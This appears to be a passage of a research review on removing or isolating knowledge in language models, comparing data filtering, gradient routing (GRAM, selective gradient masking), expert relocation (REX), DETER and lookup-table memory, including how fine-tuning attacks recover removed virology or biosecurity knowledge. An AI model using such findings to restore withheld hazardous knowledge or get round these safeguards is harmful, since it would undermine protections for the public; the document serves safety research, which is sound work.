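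Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens about a subject made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions on that subject, although filtering might be expected to make this harder because the model would not recognize the questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered models refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

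### Controlling which weights learn from a text

Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking, a form of gradient routing, is less sensitive to missing labels. Wybitul and colleagues later used it to vary entanglement. Before training, the method designates a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each block to hold the subject that the developer may want to remove. It then treats three kinds of text differently:

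| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except designated weights | All except designated weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training the model on text about other subjects while the designated weights are switched off teaches it to work without them. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

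Suppose an unlabelled article about a hospital contains a paragraph on enzymes. Every weight is allowed to learn from it, but training on labelled biology articles has already made the designated neurons respond to such text. Because a weight's gradient grows with the activation entering it, the weights that carry the output of strongly active neurons tend to change most. If those neurons already help predict the paragraph well, less error also remains for the other weights to correct. This tendency of what is learned from unlabelled text to collect in the designated weights is called absorption.

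Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They measured the size of the gradients relative to the size of the weights, without applying masking. The designated weights received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English, while the other weights received slightly stronger updates from English. They suggest that the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size. The alignment measure that Eichin and colleagues used for memorized passages could test this.

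The method still worked when many labels were missing. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had, in effect, leaked into the remaining weights. With data filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because all the text that the filter misses trains the whole model. Leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

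However, they removed these labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous material in unusual wording, and the designated weights might not have learned to respond to such text.

### Weak and strict filtering compared

Shilov and colleagues tested more realistic labelling errors by training models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Each article got a single label, so an article labelled as medicine could still contain biology. They designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block.

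They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter drops only biology articles. The strict filter also drops medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

Selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter. The resulting model's loss on adjacent subjects was between those of the two filtered models, so it had learned some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter discarded, but less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on more distant subjects, such as history and culture. Making up the difference would take about 5% more compute by one of the paper's estimates and 6% by another.

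Shilov and colleagues then trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or selective gradient masking. The original training data held about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject. Some of its resistance to relearning may come from its slightly worse general performance. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early at the same general loss, the two models converged in the later stages of relearning.

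### One model with several removable modules

A hospital laboratory may need a model that knows virology, while most users do not. With filtering, a developer would have to train a separate model for each group. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to get all the versions from one training run. AE Studio, a technology company, did the work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

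GRAM adds small extra MLPs, or modules, beside the main MLP in every layer, with one module for each restricted subject. The output of the layer is:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{main}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, the virology module is on and learns from every batch. The rest of the model helps with the prediction but learns from only some of these batches. On general text, the main model always learns, and training occasionally switches on a random module so that general performance does not depend on which modules are present.

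In the main experiment, the general weights learned from about half of the batches on restricted subjects, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes them more simply as frozen whenever the model learns from virology. Choosing this share involves a trade-off, which Roland and colleagues measured with the compute ratio. Suppose an ordinary model trains on all the data for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology as well as that model did at step 6,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6.

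They tested the trade-off on children's stories sorted by topic. When the general weights learned from none of the restricted batches, the compute ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.90 on general text. When those weights learned from all of the restricted batches, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97. In the second case, the model did better on general text because it could also learn from the restricted stories, but it kept more knowledge of the removed topics.

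The table uses compute ratios to compare GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. All the models had about 26 million weights, and GRAM updated its general weights on 30% of the restricted batches.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
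|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In one story, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the module for alien encounters was on, and with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

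For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialized code. Each module had about 49 million weights.

GRAM closely matched five filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed, using about a fifth of their total training compute. One filtered model was trained on general text alone, and each of the others on general text plus one restricted subject. GRAM was also about as resistant as the filtered models to a small amount of further training, which mostly erased MaxEnt's effect.

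GRAM's four modules can each be on or off, which gives $2^4 = 16$ configurations. Roland and colleagues tested the five that correspond to the filtered models and the one with every module on. With all four on, GRAM did as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained that way. The other ten configurations should work too, but Roland and colleagues did not report results for them.

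A simpler method did almost as well in the main comparison. It trains a model on general text, freezes it, and trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each restricted subject. The adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. They also did worse than GRAM when half of the training data had no labels. In that test, which used a smaller model with smaller modules, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption probably explains GRAM's advantage on removed subjects. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text, so the relevant module could learn from it, while the other two methods treated that text as general.

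Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and tested the configuration that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at each size, except for an unusually high virology score at 5 billion weights, which they attribute to a change in how they combined gradients. On the removed subjects, both methods fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased. They suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, while larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, which filtering can withhold. The results for the two largest sizes come from single training runs.

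Although the gap widened with model size, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out in their account of the work on Anthropic's research blog. Larger models were also more resistant to further training, but the attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every size, so it was smaller relative to their original training.

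Even a compute ratio of 0.6 may understate how much virology knowledge was removed. It puts the model level with an ordinary one 60% of the way through training, but most of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English, the format of scientific papers and general science, which it can learn elsewhere. The ratio is not comparable with Rathi and Radford's figure of 7,000, because they compared their filtered models with smaller models that had finished training. Neither ratio shows whether a model can answer a particular question about a virus, and Roland and colleagues measured only prediction loss.

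They also say that some hazardous abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them cleanly. They do not know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or whether it works in much larger models. GRAM would also complicate a developer's training process. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will.

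### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

GRAM and selective gradient masking require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) presents REX, a method meant to move knowledge after a model has learned it. REX works on models whose layers are divided into experts, with a router that chooses the experts for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to every such layer. They start as copies of the experts that are active much more often on hazardous text than on general text, and REX weakens the originals. It then trains the model on both kinds of text, letting hazardous text change only the new experts. General text is kept away from the new experts and changes only the original ones. Two extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts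 is no longer reinforced and should fade. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The table shows results for biosecurity in Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights.

| Version of the model | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 81.8% |
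| REX (deletion and RMU) | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| REX, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the experts removed only about a third of the accuracy above chance, which means much of the knowledge had stayed in the rest of the model. RMU alone lowered the score further, but most of that effect disappeared after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. More of the reduction lasted with REX. The deleted experts must have held something specific to the subject, because randomly deleting the same number of original experts in another model, Intern-S2, hardly changed the score.

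Jin and colleagues emphasize the 42.8% accuracy measured when the developer fine-tunes the full model and deletes the experts just before release. Someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts and can only fine-tune what is left. Accuracy in that case is 63.0%, or about 65% of the original margin above chance. The fine-tuning data also left out life science, so a deliberate attack with biology text might recover more. REX did better on cybersecurity in the same model, where accuracy after the same kind of fine-tuning was 35.9%, compared with 57.6% originally.

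### Suppressing a subject throughout training

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with gradient ascent. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge. They first dropped the most medical documents, which held up to a fifth of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the dropped documents.

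This worked well only when the two kinds of step kept separate optimizer records, which track past gradients and help set the size and direction of each update. In a small model, the loss on biology rose by 25.6 with shared records, compared with 0.57 with separate ones. Sharing the records did not make medicine any harder to relearn.

Bringing the largest model's loss on medical papers down to that of an unfiltered model took 2.09 million tokens of such papers, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone, 0.23 million after token filtering, and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. The advantage over document filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in the original training. With a longer attack, the model also caught up with the token-filtered model on medical exam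 questions.

Filtered models took 85 million tokens to relearn biology in Shilov and colleagues' weak-filtering test, but only 100,000 to relearn medicine in Glarou and Jaggi's. Much of the difference may come from the attack, because Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that recovered each model's performance with the fewest tokens. Their classifier may also have missed more of the text on its target subject. Comparisons between methods within one study are therefore more reliable than any claim about how many tokens an attacker would need.

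### Costs to adjacent subjects

Every method that removed medicine or biology also lowered performance on nearby subjects to some extent. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions, but they accounted for 57–75% of the fall in MMLU score in the models that REX produced for biosecurity. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on these subjects after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within about one percentage point of each other.

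Such losses may occur because text about one subject also teaches a model about others, rather than because the subjects share weights. Filtering deletes no weights, so if filtering out medical text makes a model worse at biology, that text must have been able to teach it some biology. Shilov and colleagues saw the same effect when their weak filter raised the loss on medicine, chemistry and environment, although it had dropped no articles with those labels.

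Rearranging the weights cannot avoid this tradeoff entirely. If the general weights learn from virology papers, they will pick up useful biology along with some virology. If they do not, the model loses that biology when the virology module is removed, unless the general weights learn it from other text. How often GRAM's general weights learn from restricted text determines the balance between these two outcomes.

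DETER shows that more durable removal does not always do more damage to adjacent subjects. In the largest model, loss on the correct answers to biology exam questions rose by 0.59 with DETER, compared with 0.44 with document filtering and 1.01 with token filtering. In the smallest model, however, DETER damaged biology more than any other method did.

### Separating subjects is different from separating facts and reasoning

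GRAM and selective gradient masking show that a model can keep subjects in different weights if it is trained to. They do not show that ordinary training does this. REX used extra training to try to move what an ordinary model had already learned about a subject into new experts, but deleting those experts left much of the knowledge behind.

This approach also divides the weights by subject, not by type of ability. A virology module learns whatever helps predict virology papers, including names, measurements, laboratory procedures and typical arguments. The same approach worked for Spanish, which is largely vocabulary and grammar, and for Lisp, which is as much a skill as a body of facts. Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, by contrast, applies across subjects.

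Deleting a virology module could therefore remove the ability to reason about viruses as well as the facts. To test this, researchers could switch the module off, put the necessary facts in the prompt and ask questions that require several steps of reasoning. If the model did as well as it does with the module on, the reasoning would have to come from the general weights. The closest existing evidence is O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a filtered model can use harmful information from its prompt. The curvature edit similarly had little effect on open-book questions. But a model can sometimes answer an open-book question by finding the right sentence, without reasoning.

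To separate facts from reasoning by gradient routing, a developer would have to label which parts of the text a model has to recall and which it could derive. Rathi and Radford's classifier shows that labelling individual tokens by subject is practical, but labelling them by recall or derivation would be harder. In "France won, so the team flew home to Paris", the last word follows from the rest of the sentence only if the model knows the capital of France. Roland and colleagues mention a method developed at the same time as theirs that isolates many individual facts for later removal. Even if that worked for all facts, the model might not be able to reason without them, or it might work some of them out again.

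## Whether reasoning can do without stored facts

GRAM and similar methods separate subjects from one another, whereas Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, wants to separate knowledge from thinking. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that training on the internet does two unrelated things: it fills a model with knowledge, and it builds small circuits and algorithms for solving problems. He wants researchers to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", which would look up facts as needed.

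### The argument for a cognitive core

Karpathy guesses that a good core might need only a billion weights, compared with about a trillion in leading models. He thinks most internet text is so poor that models use most of their capacity for "memory work instead of cognitive work". Patel suspects that a core could be even smaller, because an open model with 20 billion weights already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he estimated had over a trillion. Neither guess comes from an experiment.

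Karpathy also believes that knowledge hinders models, because they rely on it too much and do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He could be wrong about this even if a core is possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that extra information has a downside but doubts that it hinders models. The new proofs that AI found in 2026 are also evidence against Karpathy's claim, since large models full of stored knowledge produced them.

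The case for a core depends on three premises:

1. Recall and reasoning use different weights.
2. Removing the weights behind recall leaves reasoning intact.
3. The model can get missing facts when it needs them.

Goodfire presents its curvature edit as progress on Karpathy's question. The edit harmed recall much more than logic, which gives some support to the first two premises. But it also harmed arithmetic, and in Du and colleagues' small models, even memorized false answers depended partly on reasoning. Recall and reasoning therefore seem to overlap in ordinary models.

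Those who think a reasoning core can be separated from stored facts can reply that this overlap results from how developers train models now. If developers gave models a separate store for facts from the start, the main weights might not need to hold them. Several groups have built models this way.

### A lookup table for names and phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a lookup table developed at the AI company DeepSeek with Peking University. A standard transformer has to compute what a name refers to every time the name appears. In an example the paper cites, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents "Wales" as a country in its first layers, then as part of a royal title, and identifies Diana only at layer 6. A lookup table could supply much of this information in one step.

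Suppose the model has just read the title of a novel, *The Pianoplayers*. Engram first treats tokens as the same if they differ only in details such as capital letters or accents. It then takes the last two tokens and, separately, the last three. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each group into a row number in a table, and the model reads the vector stored in that row. Training adjusts these vectors in the same way as the other weights.

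There are too many possible groups for each to have its own row. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model that uses Engram, each table has about 16 million rows, but the vocabulary allows 9.8 billion pairs of tokens, so many pairs share a row. To reduce the confusion this causes, Engram uses eight tables for each length of group, each with a different formula for assigning groups to rows. Two pairs that share a row in one table will almost never share one in the other seven.

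The model joins the retrieved vectors into one long vector, $e$, and multiplies it by two learned matrices to get a key, $k = W_K e$, and a value, $v = W_V e$. The key determines how much of the value to use:

$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\hat{h} \cdot \hat{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's current vector at that position, $d$ is its length, and the hats mean that both vectors have been rescaled to a standard size. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the retrieved information fits the context, the gate $\alpha$ is larger and more of $v$ enters the model. If it does not fit, perhaps because another phrase shares the row, $\alpha$ falls towards zero. (The full design also mixes in the results from nearby positions.)

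In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these gates in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When they asked the model who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly named Anthony Burgess. After they compressed the tables to about one bit per number, it named Ellen Gilchrist instead.

### Whether the table improved reasoning

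Cheng and colleagues compared two models trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both had 26.7 billion weights and used the same number of them per token. One had 72 selectable experts per layer, and the other had 55 experts and a table with 5.7 billion weights.

| Test | Without the table | With the table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | +1.9 |
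| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% | +3.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | +5.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 58.4% | 60.6% | +2.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% | +2.4 |

Reasoning scores improved more than scores on plain recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the table takes over routine work from the early layers, which leaves more layers for everything else. When they compared how the two models represented names, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the other model.

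This is good evidence that a lookup can save computation. It does not support Karpathy's view that models reason better with less knowledge, because the Engram model had slightly more. The table also stores stock phrases such as "By the way", so the improvement in reasoning may have little to do with facts. Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size.

A larger table did not help every task. With 18.5 billion weights in the table, the score on BIG-Bench Hard rose to 57.5%, but the score on MATH did not improve, and accuracy on a programming test fell from 40.8% to 38.4%. The larger model may have needed more training. In smaller experiments with a fixed number of weights, the best results came from giving the table 20–25% of the weights that are inactive on any one token. A larger share made predictions worse, so the table cannot replace the computation done by the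 experts.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in a trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They focused on these two kinds of test because removing a component a model was trained with can disrupt tasks that mix several abilities. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much reasoning depends on the table.

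*Let the Gate Decide* reports that setting the tables to zero in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowered accuracy on PopQA from 52.4% to 15.6%, but on TriviaQA only from 82.8% to 68.4%. PopQA asks about more obscure people and works, so the main weights seem to keep many of the common facts even when a table is available. These were all tests of knowledge. The paper also cites work on scientific reasoning in which this kind of memory helped with some questions and hurt with others.

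A model may also learn to make little use of its table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on two small models, Logos and Praxis, describes how training left their gates almost shut, with an average value of at most 0.0141. The models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens, so the table added more noise than help. Removing it did almost no harm, and the developers released both models without it.

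### Memory banks and databases

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, developed a system at Apple that selects knowledge by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups, then split each group into 16 smaller ones three times in succession, giving four levels. In their main models, each group in the first three levels had its own block of MLP neurons. To answer a question, the system finds the closest group at each level and adds those groups' blocks to a small model called the anchor. The anchor learns from every document, while a block learns only from documents in its group, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite what the block has learned.

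They compared these blocks with an equal number of added weights that were the same for every question. With an anchor of 1.4 billion weights, choosing blocks by topic raised the average score from 51.3% to 54.9% on tests that need specific knowledge. On tests of reading comprehension and everyday language, the average rose only from 64.4% to 64.5%.

Moving rare facts into the blocks might still help the anchor by freeing some of its capacity. A 410-million-weight anchor trained with a memory bank scored 55.5% on the comprehension and language tests using only the fixed extra weights, compared with 53.2% for an ordinary model given the same amount of training. But the extra weights made the first model about 12% larger, which could account for some of the gain. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the anchor's reasoning to future work.

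In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained language models to look up specific facts in a database instead of storing them in their weights. Later versions of the paper call these limited-memory language models. To prepare the training data, a helper model went through Wikipedia text and inserted a database query before each specific fact, followed by the answer. For a sentence about Napoleon's birth, the query would contain "Napoleon" and "birth date". The main model was trained to predict the query but not the returned answer, so training did less to make it memorize the date. When the finished model writes a query, a program fetches the answer from a database of 54.6 million facts and adds it to the text.

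A 382-million-weight model of this kind wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the claims, after a penalty for short responses. An ordinary model of the same size scored 14.0%, and Llama 2, with seven billion weights, scored 34.0%. Performance on five tests of language understanding was about the same with and without the database. Zhao and colleagues describe complex reasoning as an open challenge for the method.

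The weights still held some facts. Without the database, the model correctly completed 38.5% of factual statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. It could have guessed some of these answers, but a model can also learn a fact from other parts of the training text when that fact is left out of the loss in one place.

Of these three approaches, only Engram has shown a clear improvement in reasoning, and it did not reduce the model's knowledge. The other two show that small models can gain knowledge without losing much else. None of the three has produced a core that reasons well while storing few facts.

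### Background knowledge as part of reasoning

Even if developers could remove facts cleanly, reasoning might suffer, because people use background knowledge at almost every step of solving a problem. Mowshowitz argues that knowledge is hard to separate fully from intelligence. He writes that an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

The kiwi problem shows that even understanding a question requires knowledge. A model that subtracts five kiwis because they are smaller than average has failed to use the fact that a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi. Noticing errors requires knowledge too. If a calculation gives a person's age as 300, only someone who knows roughly how long people live will check it.

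Karpathy partly accepts this. He says a model that had to look everything up could not "think in your head", so he would keep a basic curriculum and remove only esoteric knowledge. This makes the proposal more plausible, but it now separates common knowledge from rare knowledge rather than facts from methods. Pouransari and colleagues' memory bank and the curvature edit already divide knowledge in roughly this way. How much knowledge a core needed would then depend on its job, because what is esoteric for a travel assistant may be basic for a doctor.

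Peng, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Digital Metabolism*, tried to remove facts from a model while keeping its ability to use them. They trained a model with half a billion weights to name the wrong country for 15 well-known cities by default, but the right one when the prompt supplied it. Its accuracy fell from 100% to zero without the fact in the prompt and stayed at 100% with it. The model also began to write out more steps on school mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues call this only suggestive, since other parts of the training could have made its answers longer. Using a supplied fact about a city is also much easier than knowing which fact to ask for.

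### A diagnosis with the textbook supplied

A medical example makes this difference clearer. A patient is tired, losing weight and dizzy on standing. Her skin has darkened, although it is winter. Blood tests show low sodium, high potassium and slightly raised thyroid-stimulating hormone. These findings suggest Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands make too little of certain hormones. Suppose a model knows little medicine but can search a textbook.

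A model given the chapter on Addison's disease only has to match the patient's findings to a description, but whoever chose the chapter has already done most of the diagnosis. The matching task is close to the open-book questions that a model could still answer after the curvature edit.

If the model has to search the textbook on its own, it might start with tiredness and the thyroid result. These lead to the chapter on an underactive thyroid, which also lists low sodium and recommends thyroid hormone. Giving this hormone to a patient with untreated Addison's disease can cause a life-threatening crisis. The textbook contains enough information to avoid this mistake if the model checks the diagnosis without being prompted, because an underactive thyroid usually causes weight gain and does not explain the high potassium.

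A core could make up for some of its missing knowledge with a general method. It could look up all seven findings, list the possible causes of each, and favour the disease that appears on the most lists. Searching for every pair of findings as well would take another 21 searches. This method needs very little medical knowledge, and a computer can search quickly. So a defender of the core can fairly say that thorough searching replaces much of what a doctor remembers.

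The method works less well when nobody has listed the findings. For example, the patient might mention eating a lot of crisps. Craving salt is a sign of Addison's disease, but a model that lacks this fact has no basis for treating the remark as a symptom. It could look up everything she says, but this would take more and more time and turn up more false leads. Automatic retrieval does not fully solve the problem. Pouransari and colleagues' system chooses its blocks by their similarity to the question, so it may miss a disease that nothing in the question suggests.

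A doctor's knowledge is also hard to divide into facts and methods. "If sodium is low, check potassium" is a method, but it works because of facts about adrenal hormones. A model could keep the rule and lose those facts, but it would then have more trouble recognizing exceptions, such as a high potassium reading caused by blood cells that burst in the sample tube. Specialist methods are often largely facts in a form that someone can act on. General methods, such as ruling out possibilities one at a time, are easier to separate from any particular subject.

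Researchers could test how much this matters by comparing an ordinary model with one trained without medical text, like Rathi and Radford's models but large enough to diagnose patients. Both would diagnose the same cases with the relevant textbook chapter, with the whole textbook to search, and with no book. If the filtered model matched the ordinary one when given the chapter but did worse when it had to search, it would be missing the knowledge that guides a search. If it matched the ordinary model both with the chapter and when searching, the case for a cognitive core would be much stronger.

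### Looking up or rederiving what was removed

If a strong reasoner can easily get missing facts, as the argument's third premise holds, removing hazardous knowledge from it gives less protection. This would be especially true of a cognitive core, because its developers would have trained it to notice what it does not know and look it up.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use harmful information supplied in the prompt. A reply published with Roland and colleagues' account of GRAM argues that removing such information from a model is useful anyway. Teaching a model virology through its prompt takes a lot of text, perhaps millions of tokens, and the developer of a closed model can monitor that text and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Making the model derive the knowledge again also takes extra computation. This reply is convincing for models that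 run on a developer's own computers. But people who can download the weights can keep their prompts private, so the extra computation is the only obstacle left.

Keeping knowledge in a separate store also lets the developer block or delete parts of it. When Pouransari and colleagues blocked the most relevant sixteenth of their memory bank, accuracy on the atomic numbers of elements fell from 70% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues could make a model forget invented authors by deleting their database entries, with no loss of other abilities. But that database holds short facts about named things. A laboratory procedure does not fit that format, so much of it would probably stay in the weights. Users of a downloaded model could also connect it to their own store.

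How much a model can rederive depends on the kind of knowledge. It cannot recover an arbitrary detail, such as a password or the date of an unrecorded meeting, by reasoning, but it may be able to work out a consequence of general principles. The 2026 proofs are an extreme example of this, though mathematics is a favourable case because a model can check a proof without interacting with the physical world.

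Practical know-how often comes from trial and error, and experienced people may never write it down. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, with four plausible ways to do each, and only one of the $4^{10}$ (about a million) combinations works. If a model can rule out half of the options at every step by reasoning, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations remain, still far too many for most people to try in a laboratory. On this view, removing know-how protects more than removing facts that a model could infer, as long as the details are not easy to find elsewhere.

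The protection is weaker if the user can tell the model what happened after each attempt. If every failed attempt reveals one step that went wrong, the user needs at most ten failures to fix all ten steps in this example. Real failures rarely reveal this much, and working out what they mean may take experience. But interpreting unexpected results is the kind of reasoning that a cognitive core is meant to keep. A model with the know-how removed could therefore still help a user who has the equipment, materials and time to keep experimenting, even if it could not write a working procedure at the start.
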